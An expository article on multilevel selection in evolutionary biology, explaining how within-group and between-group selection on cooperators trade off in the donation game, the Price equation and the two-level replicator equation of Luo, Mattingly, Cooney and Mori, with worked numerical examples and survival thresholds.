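# Multilevel selection and cooperation: how selection within groups and between groups trade off in the two-level replicator model

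## Why is cooperation hard to explain, and what could competition between groups add?

Multilevel selection is the idea that natural selection works at more than one level at once, with individuals competing inside groups while groups compete with each other. Biologists use it mostly to study cooperation, meaning behaviour that benefits others but puts the individual at a disadvantage. A standard example is the warning cry, which makes the caller easier for a predator to find but helps its neighbours escape, whether or not they ever call themselves. If calling is heritable, silent animals should leave more offspring than callers in every flock, and callers should disappear. One reason they might not is that flocks with many callers lose fewer members, and so grow faster, than flocks with few.

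The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson build their definition of altruism on this conflict. In their *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited* (2011), altruists are less fit than selfish members of the same group, but groups with more altruists are fitter than groups with fewer. Game theorists call the two types cooperators and defectors. Which effect prevails depends on how large each one is, so a model in which one can count offspring is helpful.

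### The donation game and the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the donation game, two individuals meet. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, while a defector incurs no cost and gives nothing. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, measured in offspring. Two cooperators each get 3 − 1 = 2, and two defectors each get 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. Defecting therefore yields 1 more than cooperating whether the partner cooperates (3 against 2) or defects (0 against −1). Yet both individuals do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

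The donation game is one example of a Prisoner's Dilemma, which is any game with payoffs T > R > P > S. Two cooperators each get R (the reward), and two defectors each get P (the punishment). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T (the temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Cooney's *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2018) uses this ranking. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, it is 3 > 2 > 0 > −1.

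In a large group where everyone meets everyone, what matters is the average payoff. Let x, the group composition, be the fraction of cooperators in the group. A cooperator then averages π_C(x) = xR + (1 − x)S, and a defector averages π_D(x) = xT + (1 − x)P. The difference between them is the defector's advantage:

π(x) = π_D(x) − π_C(x) = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)

Both brackets are positive in any Prisoner's Dilemma, so defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the group's composition. In the donation game their advantage is c, however many cooperators there are. The group payoff G(x), the average over all members, is (b − c)x, or 2x with these numbers, so it rises steadily with the fraction of cooperators. In some other Prisoner's Dilemmas the group payoff does not rise steadily, and a mixed group can have the highest payoff.

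### Selection inside a single group

The standard description of change within one group is the replicator equation, which Cooney, in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019), credits to Taylor and Jonker. Its rule is that a type's share grows in proportion to how far the type's payoff exceeds the group average. For cooperators this gives

dx/dt = x[π_C(x) − G(x)]

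Since G(x) = xπ_C(x) + (1 − x)π_D(x), the square bracket equals (1 − x)[π_C(x) − π_D(x)], and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)π(x)

The factor x(1 − x) is positive whenever both types are present, and in a Prisoner's Dilemma π(x) is positive too, so x falls toward 0 from any starting point between 0 and 1. A group of only cooperators stays that way until a defector appears. The equation can be solved exactly for the donation game, where the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e^(−ct) after time t. A group that starts with 80% cooperators has about 60% after one unit of time and less than 3% after five. Its payoff falls from 1.6 to about 0.05 over those five units, because few cooperators remain to provide benefits.

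The result also applies beyond genetic evolution. Cooney, Levin, Mori and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* that the same equation follows from models of social learning, in which individuals change their behaviour by their own decisions instead of by inheritance.

### Two groups instead of one

Now take two groups of 100. Group A has 80 cooperators and group B has 20, so that cooperators make up exactly half of the 200 individuals. Each individual has 2 offspring plus its payoff in the donation game and then dies, and offspring behave as their parents did. (The payoffs below treat a member's chance of meeting a cooperator as equal to its group's x, which is very nearly right in a group of 100.)

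In group A a cooperator's payoff is 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and a defector's is 2.4. In group B a cooperator's payoff is −0.4 and a defector's is 0.6.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among the parents | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Offspring per cooperator | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Offspring per defector | 4.4 | 2.6 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 272 | 32 | 304 |
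| All offspring | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Share of cooperators, before | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of cooperators, after | 75.6% | 13.3% | 50.7% |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because group A, where most of the cooperators live, produces 360 offspring to group B's 240. This difference slightly outweighs the cooperators' losses within the groups.

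Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A trend that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* illustrates it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the early 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, which looked like bias, but the gap arose because most of the women had applied to the most competitive departments. The two groups above differ in growth instead. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes the same effect in two competing strains, one of which declines in every group but increases in the pooled population. Experimenters have also examined the effect in laboratory microbes.

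### Why the gain does not last by itself

The cooperators' gain is two thirds of a percentage point, and what becomes of it depends on where the offspring go.

Suppose the offspring stay in their parents' group and both groups keep growing by the same rule. The overall share of cooperators rises once more, to 51.6%, because group A is now the larger group and still grows faster. The share then falls to 51.4%, 49.1% and 44.5%, and by the tenth generation it is about 10%. By then group A makes up nearly the whole population, so its faster growth can hardly raise the overall share, and cooperators decline as they would in any single group.

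Complete mixing also reduces cooperation. If all 600 offspring pool and then settle into new groups that each contain 50.7% cooperators, no group outgrows any other, and the share of cooperators drops to 42.4% in one generation. For cooperation to spread, groups with more offspring must also contribute more to the next generation. If each site has room for only 100 animals, groups A and B contribute equally however many offspring they had, and the overall share immediately falls from 50% to 44.4%.

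So the population has to keep producing groups that differ, and the more cooperative ones have to keep contributing more offspring. For the donation game it is possible to work out how different the groups must be. Let m be the overall fraction of cooperators and V the variance of x between groups of equal size. Cooperators increase in the next generation only if

V > (c/b) × m(1 − m)

Here m(1 − m) is the largest possible variance, which V reaches when every group is either all cooperators or all defectors. With b = 3, c = 1 and m = 0.5, the variance has to exceed a third of 0.25, or about 0.083. Groups with 80% and 20% cooperators have a variance of 0.09, just above this threshold. If the groups had started at 75% and 25%, the variance would have been 0.0625, and cooperators would have fallen from 50% to 47.9%.

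Chance alone produces much less variance than this. When individuals settle at random into groups of 100, the variance is around a hundredth of m(1 − m). Wilson (1976), in *A Theory of Group Selection*, found that under random settling a trait spreads only if it raises its bearer's own number of offspring, even if it raises everyone else's by more. A trait that leaves its bearer with fewer offspring, like cooperation in the donation game, can spread only if groups differ by more than chance would make them. Relatives that stay together produce such groups, even if families mix within them. In an example Wilson gave, female insects arrive at a site at random, each lays a batch of e eggs, and the larvae mix within the site. A trait can then spread even when its bearer loses up to e − 1 times the benefit that it gives each groupmate.

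### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, found a general way to split a change like the one in the table into its two parts. The change in the overall fraction of cooperators equals the covariance, across groups, between a group's relative output and its composition, plus the average change of composition inside groups, with each group counting in proportion to its output. In symbols:

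Δx̄ = Cov(W_j, x_j) + E(W_j Δx_j)

Here x_j is the composition of group j, Δx_j is the change in that composition over one generation, and W_j is the group's offspring per member divided by the population average. The bar and the E both denote averages over groups, weighted by starting size. Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the covariance measures between-group selection and the other term measures within-group selection.

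In the example, members have an average of 3 offspring across the population, 3.6 in group A and 2.4 in group B, so W is 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The covariance between W and the share of cooperators in each group is 0.06. Within the groups, the share of cooperators changes by −0.0444 in A and −0.0667 in B, and the average of these changes, weighted by W, is −0.0533. Adding this to the covariance gives +0.0067, so the share of cooperators in the population rises from 50% to 50.7%.

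The equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population. Some critics, van Veelen among them, have compared it to a footballer saying that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner agrees that the equation predicts nothing and defends it as a definition of selection. That seems a fair defence, but it leaves the long-run question open. Given one generation's groups and their output, the equation splits up that generation's change, but it gives no rule for how the groups will be distributed ten or a hundred generations later. As in the isolated groups above, the covariance can be large enough at the start and then shrink to almost nothing.

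### The early dispute over group selection

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the ecologist Vero Copner Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding so as not to exhaust their food. An animal that held back would seem bound to lose out to a greedier neighbour. Wynne-Edwards answered that where the interests of individual and group conflict, "group selection is bound to win" (quoted in Borrello, *Wynne-Edwards, Vero Copner*), because overgrazing groups decline and others replace them. John Maynard Smith examined the claim in *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964) with a model of an imaginary species of mouse, which Wilson retells in Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 8 Anatomy of a Model*. A single fertilised female founds each haystack, and her descendants breed there for some generations. Then all the mice leave,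 mate across the whole population and found new haystacks. Aggressive mice displace docile ones inside a haystack, but an all-docile haystack produces more mice. Maynard Smith assumed that if even one of the four founding genes (two from the female, two from her mate) is aggressive, aggression has taken over completely by the time the mice leave. This assumption is severe, because when half of the genes in the population are docile, only one haystack in sixteen starts without an aggressive gene, and each of those must produce fifteen times as many mice as each of the others for the docile gene to hold its share. Maynard Smith concluded that aggression almost always wins.

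George Williams reached a similar conclusion in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966): group selection was possible in theory, but selection on individuals was faster and would undermine it in all but very unusual conditions. Most biologists agreed, and in 1977 Wynne-Edwards told a conference that he did too, though he soon changed his mind again. Price had published his covariance equation in 1970 and extended it in 1972 to selection on several levels. In 1975 Wilson published a model that required neither long isolation nor complete takeover. Many organisms, he observed, feed, compete and meet predators in small local groups, or trait-groups, then disperse and mix before new groups form. Defectors gain on cooperators inside each trait-group, but dispersal comes before they have eliminated them, and the extra offspring of the more cooperative groups spread through the whole population.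 Wilson saw individual selection and group selection as two ends of a continuum, with natural populations somewhere between them. He conceded that his model could explain no trait that kin selection (selection through benefits to relatives, who tend to carry the same genes) could not also explain, but he thought it increased the number of situations in which such traits evolve.

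## How is the two-level replicator equation built?

The Price equation splits a change in cooperation into two parts once we know how each group did. To predict the next change, we also need a rule for how individuals and groups replace each other. Luo proposed a simple rule in a Duke University doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic methods for multiscale evolutionary dynamics* (2013), and then presented it to biologists in *A unifying framework reveals key properties of multilevel selection* (2014). Luo was thinking of disease as well as cooperation. A virus strain that multiplies fast crowds out slower strains inside a patient, but a patient too ill to leave the house infects fewer people. The fast strain corresponds to defectors, the slow strain to cooperators, and each patient to a group.

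### Groups as balls in urns

The population consists of m groups of n individuals each, and both numbers stay fixed. Individuals and groups both reproduce at random times. An individual's offspring behaves as its parent did and replaces a randomly chosen member of the same group. A group produces an exact copy of itself, which replaces a randomly chosen group.

A row of urns numbered from 0 to n, with one ball for each group, can represent the population. Each ball sits in the urn whose number matches its group's count of cooperators. The ball moves down one urn when a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, moves up one when a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, and stays where it is when an offspring replaces someone of its own type. When one group copies itself over another, the replaced group's ball moves straight to the copied group's urn, however far away that is.

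Luo and Mattingly (2017), in *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales*, illustrate this with three groups of three individuals. Group 1 has three cooperators, group 2 has none and group 3 has two, so the balls start in urns 3, 0 and 2. A defector in group 3 then reproduces and its offspring replaces a cooperator, so ball 3 moves from urn 2 to urn 1. Next, group 1 copies itself and the copy replaces group 2, so ball 2 moves from urn 0 to urn 3. Luo writes in *Research statement* that the main advantage of this picture is that events at both scales become movements of the same balls, which makes the mathematics much simpler.

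### How often the balls move, and what λ measures

In Luo's original model a cooperator reproduces at rate 1 and a defector at the faster rate 1 + s, whatever the composition of their group. A group copies itself at rate w(1 + rx), so its rate rises in a straight line with its fraction of cooperators x. In *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Cooney took both sets of rates from the payoffs of a game instead:

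- a cooperator reproduces at rate 1 + w_I π_C(x)
- a defector reproduces at rate 1 + w_I π_D(x)
- a group copies itself at rate Λ(1 + w_G G(x))

The number w_I sets how strongly payoff affects an individual's reproduction, and w_G sets how strongly a group's average payoff affects the group's reproduction. Λ sets how often groups copy themselves compared with how often individuals reproduce.

Suppose a group has two cooperators and one defector playing the donation game, with b = 3, c = 1 and w_I = 0.1. The defector meets two cooperators, gets 3, and reproduces at rate 1.3. Each cooperator meets one individual of each type, averages 0.5, and reproduces at rate 1.05. The defector's offspring replaces a cooperator two times in three, so the ball moves down at rate 1.3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.87. It moves up at rate 2 × 1.05 × 1/3 = 0.70. If payoffs had no effect, both rates would be 0.67. Selection within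 the group therefore adds a slight downward bias to a movement that is mostly chance, and the bias is clear only when groups are large.

(A cooperator among defectors gets −1, which with w_I = 0.1 still leaves it a positive rate of 0.9. Cooney avoids the problem by assuming that no payoff is negative. Adding the same constant to all four payoffs makes this true of any game, and it changes neither the defector's advantage π(x) nor the differences in payoff between groups.)

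The relative strength of between-group selection combines these three numbers:

λ = Λ w_G / w_I

The constant 1 in each rate is missing from this formula because births that happen regardless of payoff favour nobody on average. λ therefore depends both on how often groups and individuals reproduce and on how strongly payoff affects their rates. If groups copy themselves fifty times less often than individuals reproduce (Λ = 0.02), but payoff matters fifty times more to a group's rate than to an individual's, then λ is 1. A very large λ can mean that groups replace each other very often or that payoffs hardly affect who reproduces inside a group.

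Luo and Mattingly define λ as wr/s, which differs from the λ above by a factor that depends on the game. For the donation game, their λ is (b − c)/c times the one above, so it is twice as large when b = 3 and c = 1. Readers therefore have to convert λ values before comparing them between the papers.

### From counting balls to an equation

Write x = i/n for a ball in urn i. Such a group has nx cooperators and n(1 − x) defectors, and its ball moves

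- up at rate n x(1 − x)[1 + w_I π_C(x)]
- down at rate n x(1 − x)[1 + w_I π_D(x)]

Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x) because a move requires a parent of one type and a victim of the other. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives −n w_I x(1 − x)π(x) urns per unit of time. Each urn is a step of 1/n in x, so the group's composition drifts at −w_I x(1 − x)π(x). This is the replicator equation for a single group, slowed by the factor w_I.

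In between-group selection, each group of composition x produces copies of itself at rate Λ(1 + w_G G(x)). Copies of other groups replace every group at the same rate, Λ(1 + w_G Ḡ), where Ḡ is the average group payoff in the population. Groups of composition x therefore multiply at the net rate Λw_G[G(x) − Ḡ].

Cooney then takes the number of groups, m, and the group size, n, to infinity in two steps, starting with m. Let f_i be the share of groups in urn i. One event changes f_i by 1/m, and the number of events per unit of time grows in proportion to m. The variance that chance adds to f_i is therefore of order m × 1/m² = 1/m, which vanishes as m goes to infinity. This leaves n + 1 deterministic ordinary differential equations, one for each urn.

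In the second step n goes to infinity and the urns merge into a continuous line from 0 to 1. For finite n, chance births inside groups still spread the balls out, at a rate of order 1/n, so groups that start in the same urn end up in different ones. This spreading also disappears in the limit and only the drift is left. The shares f_i become a density f(t,x), such that f(t,x)dx is the share of groups with compositions between x and x + dx at time t. Dividing through by w_I, which means counting time in units of 1/w_I, gives the two-level replicator equation:

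∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)π(x) f(t,x)] + λ f(t,x)[G(x) − ∫₀¹ G(y) f(t,y) dy]

With w_I = 0.1, one unit of time in this equation is ten units in the original process, or about ten births per individual.

The first term on the right describes the movement of groups towards defection. A group at x moves along the line at speed x(1 − x)π(x). The term is a derivative because the number of groups in a short stretch of the line rises when more arrive from the more cooperative side than leave towards the less cooperative side. In the donation game with c = 1, groups move fastest at x = 0.5, where their speed is 0.25. At x = 0.99 the speed is only about 0.01, because the few defectors in such a group together have few chances to replace anyone, however well each of them does.

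The second term makes a group composition more common if its payoff exceeds the average group payoff Ḡ, which is given by the integral, and rarer if its payoff falls short. This is the replicator equation applied to whole groups instead of individuals. The term's gains and losses cancel when summed over all compositions, and the first term moves no groups past either end of the range of compositions, so the shares always add up to 1.

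Cooney analysed each term separately. With λ = 0, only the decline of cooperation within each group remains. With only the second term, the population concentrates on whichever of the compositions present has the highest group payoff. The two terms are harder to analyse together because transport lowers the payoff of the groups that are currently growing, while their growth raises the average payoff that every group must exceed to grow.

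### What Luo and Mattingly proved, and what Cooney added

The argument above is a sketch, and it takes the limits one after the other. Luo and Mattingly gave a proof for Luo's model in which m and n go to infinity together, in any proportion, so the order of the limits does not matter. They drew each group's starting composition independently from some distribution and showed that, over any fixed stretch of time, the random process converges to the solution of the equation with that starting distribution. The result is restricted to a fixed stretch of time because a finite population without mutation eventually ends up with only one type. In a second limit, where selection weakens as the population grows, they obtained an equation that is still random.

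Their proof covers a defector's advantage that is the same in every group and a group rate that rises linearly with x. The donation game meets both conditions, but many other games do not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4.5, R = 2.5, P = 2 and S = 1, from a family that Cooney solved exactly, the defector's advantage is π(x) = 1 + x, so it doubles from groups of nearly all defectors to groups of nearly all cooperators. The group payoff is G(x) = 2 + 1.5x − x², which peaks at about 2.56 with 75% cooperators and falls to 2.5 when everyone cooperates. Luo's model allows neither a varying advantage nor a peak below full cooperation. Cooney derived the equation for games heuristically, so the step from random process to equation had less rigorous support for this wider class than in Luo's case.

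Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation...*, no longer require π(x) and G(x) to come from a game. They allow any functions with continuous derivatives, which also covers models of social learning and of protocells, the simple compartments that may have preceded living cells.

### Following a group through time

The equation describes the whole distribution at once, but one can solve it by following one group at a time. Mathematicians call this the method of characteristics. Pick a starting composition and give the groups that have it a weight q, their share of the population. Two ordinary equations then describe what happens to them:

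dx/dt = −x(1 − x)π(x)

dq/dt = λ[G(x) − Ḡ]q

The within-group part of the equation involves only the group's own composition, so it can be solved without knowing anything about the other groups. The between-group part depends on the average Ḡ, which is calculated from all the groups.

Suppose half of a very large number of groups start with 80% cooperators and the other half with 20%, like the two groups in the earlier donation game, and let λ = 1. Solving the equations gives the following.

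| Time | Cooperators in type A groups | Cooperators in type B groups | Type A's share of all groups | Cooperators overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 13.2% | 64.4% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 8.4% | 75.7% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 3.3% | 87.8% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 93.8% | 2.5% |

Type A takes over most of the population, but by then it has few cooperators left. Its share approaches a limit of 16/17, about 94%, because the payoffs of the two types become almost equal once both consist almost entirely of defectors. A larger λ would raise that limit and make the early rise in cooperation higher and longer. It would not change the composition columns, which depend only on selection within groups, so cooperation would still disappear in the end.

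A population spread over the whole line can behave differently. To find its density at x at time t, one traces x back to the composition x₀ where groups now at x must have started. One then adjusts the initial density at x₀ for how much within-group selection has squeezed or stretched that part of the line and for the weight those groups have gained. The unknown average Ḡ changes every group's weight by the same factor, so one can leave it out and rescale at the end to make the shares add up to 1. Luo and Mattingly justify this step with a short proof. Cooney and Mori use the same method and point out that the version without the average describes a growing biological population in which groups multiply and none disappear.

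Luo and Mattingly carry this out for a uniform start, where every composition from 0 to 1 is equally common. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, their solution is

f(t,x) proportional to [e^(−t) + x(1 − e^(−t))]^(2λ − 2)

The bracket increases with x. If λ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the density shifts towards defection, while if λ is above 1, it shifts towards cooperation. At λ = 1 the exponent is zero and the distribution stays uniform, with 50% cooperators on average, even though selection acts in every mixed group.

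Cooperation collapsed in the table, which used the same game, the same λ and the same starting average. The outcomes differ because of the groups that start close to full cooperation. With c = 1, a group that starts with 80% cooperators falls to 50% after 1.4 units of time, while one that starts at 99% takes 4.6 units and one that starts at 99.99% takes 9.2. A uniform distribution of groups includes some arbitrarily close to 100%, so as the less cooperative groups lose their cooperators, there are always others that have hardly changed and have been gaining weight the whole time.

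### How fast average cooperation changes

The average fraction of cooperators, x̄, is the integral of x f(t,x) over all compositions. To find its rate of change, multiply the two-level equation by x and integrate. Integrating the transport term by parts gives −∫ x(1 − x)π(x) f dx, because nothing flows past the ends of the line. The other term gives λ times the average of xG(x) minus the product of the averages of x and G(x), which is the definition of a covariance. So

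dx̄/dt = λ Cov(x, G(x)) − E[x(1 − x)π(x)]

where E is the average over all groups. Cooney and Mori write the whole model in an integrated form from which this follows in one line.

These are the two components of the Price equation. Over a short time dt, a group with composition x has relative output 1 + λ[G(x) − Ḡ]dt. The covariance of this output with x, λ Cov(x, G(x))dt, is the effect of between-group selection. The group's composition changes by −x(1 − x)π(x)dt, and the average of this change across groups is the effect of within-group selection. The Price equation weights each group's internal change by its relative output, but this weighting drops out in continuous time because it only adds terms of order dt².

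For the two types of group at time 0, the covariance is 2 × 0.09 = 0.18 and the within-group loss is 0.16, so cooperation initially rises at a rate of 0.02 when λ = 1. Price's terms for the two groups of 100 were 0.06 and 0.0533, exactly a third as large, because that population averaged three offspring per member. So λ = 1 gives the same balance as that earlier example, where one extra offspring counted equally for its parent and for its group. For the uniform distribution, the covariance is 2 × 1/12 and the within-group loss is 1/6, so they cancel at λ = 1, as in the exact solution.

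The formula also extends the earlier condition on how much groups must differ. The average of x(1 − x) is x̄(1 − x̄) − V, where V is again the variance of x between groups. In the donation game, cooperation is therefore increasing at a given moment if

V > c x̄(1 − x̄) / [c + λ(b − c)]

Setting λ = 1 gives the earlier threshold. With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all individuals cooperating, the variance must exceed 0.125 at λ = 0.5, 0.083 at λ = 1 and 0.05 at λ = 2.

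The variance changes over time at a rate that depends on the skewness of the distribution, whose rate of change depends on further details of its shape, and so on. The current values of x̄ and V are therefore not enough to predict future values of x̄. The two-level equation avoids this problem by following the whole distribution, but it requires specific functions for π(x) and G(x), which Price's identity does not.

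The earlier example measured a group's success by the number of individual offspring it produced, while the two-level model counts copies of the group. Philosophers of biology call these multilevel selection 1 and multilevel selection 2, and the classical view treats them as different processes. Bourrat (2023) argues against that view in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*. The dispute matters little for the two-level equation, because every copy of a group adds exactly n individuals, so the two counts give the same shares.

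### What the equation assumes

The model assumes infinitely many groups of infinite size, which removes two kinds of chance. The population can no longer lose its best groups by accident, and a group can no longer become more cooperative through chance births, as the ball in urn 2 did at a rate of 0.70 in the small example.

The model also assumes that groups copy themselves exactly, which few real groups do. If a group of ten with eight cooperators splits at random into two halves, there is a 4 in 9 chance that both defectors land in the same half, leaving one group with 60% cooperators and one with 100%. Splitting can therefore create groups that are more cooperative than their parent. Exact copying cannot, but it preserves the differences between groups, which Wilson's model blurs by having individuals mix and settle again every generation. It is hard to say in general whether assuming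 exact copying helps or hurts cooperators. Simon's *A dynamical model of two-level selection* lets groups split and die out at rates that can depend on the state of the whole population, but the resulting equations have to be solved numerically.

Nobody moves between groups, and offspring always behave as their parents did. These assumptions matter most for all-cooperator groups, which therefore stay all-cooperator forever. Luo and Mattingly show that if even a small share of groups starts at exactly x = 1, these groups eventually replace all the others for any positive λ. A single migrant or mutant defector in each of them would start the usual decline in cooperation. Luo and Mattingly mention more general models by other mathematicians that include migration, mutation or changing population sizes, and note that these models' long-term behaviour is harder to work out.

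The model also assumes that all groups have the same size, that everyone in a group is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that a copy of a group is equally likely to replace any group in the population, regardless of distance or strength. A group's rate of copying depends only on its own composition, so groups compete for places in the population without direct conflict.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, no group ever becomes more cooperative than it was at the start, because the model assumes exact copying, infinite size, and no migration or mutation. Within-group selection lowers the share of cooperators in every mixed group, and between-group selection can only copy groups as they are. The long-run fate of cooperation therefore depends on how many groups start out close to full cooperation, as well as on λ.

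## When does cooperation survive?

Luo and Mattingly worked out when cooperation survives in the simplest version of the two-level equation, where the defector's advantage is π(x) = 1 in every group and the group payoff is G(x) = x. The donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 has these functions, and in that game their λ equals Cooney's. The long-run outcome depends only on λ and the tail exponent θ, which measures how scarce groups near full cooperation are in the starting population.

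If λ is no larger than θ, cooperation dies out. If λ is larger, the population settles into a permanent mixture of groups with the density

f(x) proportional to x^(λ−θ−1) × (1 − x)^(θ−1)

Statisticians call this a Beta(λ − θ, θ) distribution. The average fraction of cooperators in it is 1 − θ/λ.

When λ = 4 and θ = 1, the density is 3x² and the average fraction of cooperators is 3/4. About 27% of the groups have more than 90% cooperators, and 12.5% have fewer than half. If λ stays at 4 and θ = 2, the density is 6x(1 − x), the average is 1/2, and fewer than 3% of the groups have more than 90% cooperators. The average falls to 1/4 at θ = 3, and cooperators disappear at θ = 4.

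The average depends only on the ratio of θ to λ, while the shape of the distribution depends on both numbers. If λ = 1 and θ = 1/2, the average is again 1/2, but now a fifth of the groups have more than 90% cooperators and another fifth have fewer than 10%.

### Why there are many steady states

In a steady state, the two terms of the equation cancel at every x. Suppose the density f is proportional to x^(p−1) (1 − x)^(q−1), where p and q are positive. The transport term is the derivative of x(1 − x)f, which equals f × [p − (p + q)x]. The between-group term is λf × (x − x̄), where x̄ is the average fraction of cooperators. They cancel at every x only if p + q = λ and p = λx̄.

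So q can be any number between 0 and λ, and each value gives a different steady state, with average cooperation 1 − q/λ. Which steady state the population reaches depends on the starting distribution as well as λ, because q equals that distribution's tail exponent.

Even in a steady state, every mixed group keeps losing cooperators, and copies of more cooperative groups replace it. With λ = 4 and θ = 1, selection within groups lowers average cooperation at a rate of 0.15. The variance between groups is 0.0375, so selection between groups raises average cooperation at the same rate, 4 × 0.0375 = 0.15.

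### What the tail exponent measures

If the share of groups with composition above 1 − ε is close to Cε^θ for every small ε, where C is a positive constant, then θ is the tail exponent. Making ε ten times smaller divides this share by about 10^θ. The table gives examples with C = 1.

| θ | Groups above 90% cooperators | Above 99% | Above 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31.6% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
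| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |

A uniform distribution has θ = 1. A larger θ means fewer groups close to full cooperation, which is bad for cooperators.

θ is unrelated to how much cooperation there is at the start. Suppose that 99% of groups contain only defectors and the remaining 1% are spread evenly over all compositions. Only one individual in 200 cooperates, but θ is still 1, because the constant C can be as small as one likes. With λ = 4 the descendants of that 1% make up half of all groups in a little under two units of time, and average cooperation goes on to reach 75%. Now suppose instead that all groups are spread evenly between 80% and 99% cooperators. Almost nine individuals in ten cooperate at the start, yet cooperation dies out whatever the value of λ.

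### Why the groups near full cooperation matter most

In a group that is nearly all cooperators, the fraction of defectors z = 1 − x grows roughly like e^(π(1)t), where π(1) is a lone defector's advantage in a group of cooperators. If π(1) = 1, this fraction increases tenfold every 2.3 units of time, so a group that starts at 99.9% cooperators takes about 2.3 units longer to fall to 50% than one that starts at 99%.

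A group that still has 50% cooperators at time 20 must descend from one that started with about two defectors per billion members. Its line spent nearly all of that time close to full cooperation, where groups are copied at a high rate. A group that started with 90% cooperators lost most of them long before. At any late time, then, the mixed groups descend from groups that started almost entirely cooperative, and the later the time, the closer to full cooperation those ancestors must have been at the start.

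This also explains why θ never changes. Groups within ε of full cooperation at time t started within about εe^(−π(1)t) of it, and their share at the start was C(εe^(−π(1)t))^θ, which is still proportional to ε^θ. Between-group selection has multiplied the shares of all these groups by nearly the same factor, since their payoffs are nearly equal. Only the constant C has changed, so the population can't settle into a steady state with a different θ from the one it started with.

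### A long rise followed by a collapse

Suppose that 99% of groups contain only defectors and the other 1% have 99.9% cooperators. With λ = 4 and the same payoffs as before, the average fraction of cooperators changes as follows.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 1% | 35% | 96% | 98% | 87% | 48% | 4% |

The cooperative groups replace nearly all the others within two units of time. Defectors within these groups are still rare then, but they increase by a factor of e per unit of time and outnumber the cooperators by time 7. Stopping the model at time 3 would therefore give the false impression that cooperation had won.

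Luo and Mattingly note that this kind of excursion can last as long as one likes if the best groups start close enough to full cooperation. Starting them at 99.9999% instead of 99.9% would postpone the collapse by 6.9 units. Increasing λ would speed up the rise but not postpone the collapse. With the 99.9% start, no group has more than 48% cooperators at time 7, however strongly groups compete. Luo and Mattingly prove that cooperation always dies out if there is any gap between the most cooperative groups and full cooperation, so θ is then in effect infinite. This is also why cooperation collapsed in the earlier example, where the two types of group started at 80% and 20% cooperators.

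At the other extreme, θ is 0 if some groups contain no defectors. Luo and Mattingly found that such groups take over for any positive λ, and Cooney and Mori showed that this also holds in games where a mixed group has the highest payoff. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4.5, where the group payoff peaks at 75% cooperators, groups near that peak at first multiply faster than all-cooperator groups, but they soon lose their cooperators and their advantage. The all-cooperator groups keep their payoff and eventually outnumber the rest.

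### The general threshold

Cooney and Mori found the threshold for a much wider class of models by comparing two growth rates. The comparison is easiest when groups multiply at rate λG(x) and none disappear.

Groups that have lost nearly all their cooperators multiply at rate λG(0).

Next, count the groups that still have at least half cooperators at time t. They descend from groups that started within some constant times e^(−π(1)t) of full cooperation, and the share of such groups at the start was proportional to e^(−θπ(1)t). Their lines spent almost all of the time near x = 1, so between-group selection multiplied them by roughly e^(λG(1)t). The number of groups with at least half cooperators therefore grows at the rate

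λG(1) − θπ(1)

The first term is how fast nearly pure groups multiply. The second is how fast one runs out of ancestors that were pure enough at the start. Cooperation survives if this rate exceeds λG(0), which happens when λ is above the threshold

λ* = θπ(1) / [G(1) − G(0)]

With π = 1 and G(x) = x this reduces to λ* = θ, as Luo and Mattingly found.

Apart from θ, the threshold λ* depends only on the defector's advantage in an otherwise cooperative group and the payoff difference between an all-cooperator and an all-defector group. Payoffs at intermediate compositions do not affect it, because every group passes through the middle of the range in a limited time but can stay near x = 1 much longer if it starts close enough. The average of π(x) over all compositions does not matter either. For example, a defector's advantage among other defectors could be ten times larger without changing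 λ*.

The steady states have the same structure in general. Cooney and Mori show that their density behaves like (1 − x)^(θ−1) near full cooperation and like x^(ν−1) near full defection, where

ν = {λ[G(1) − G(0)] − θπ(1)} / π(0)

If λ is above λ*, ν is positive and the density has a finite integral. Otherwise the density grows so steeply near x = 0 that its integral is infinite, and no steady state of this kind exists. This is a second way to derive the same threshold.

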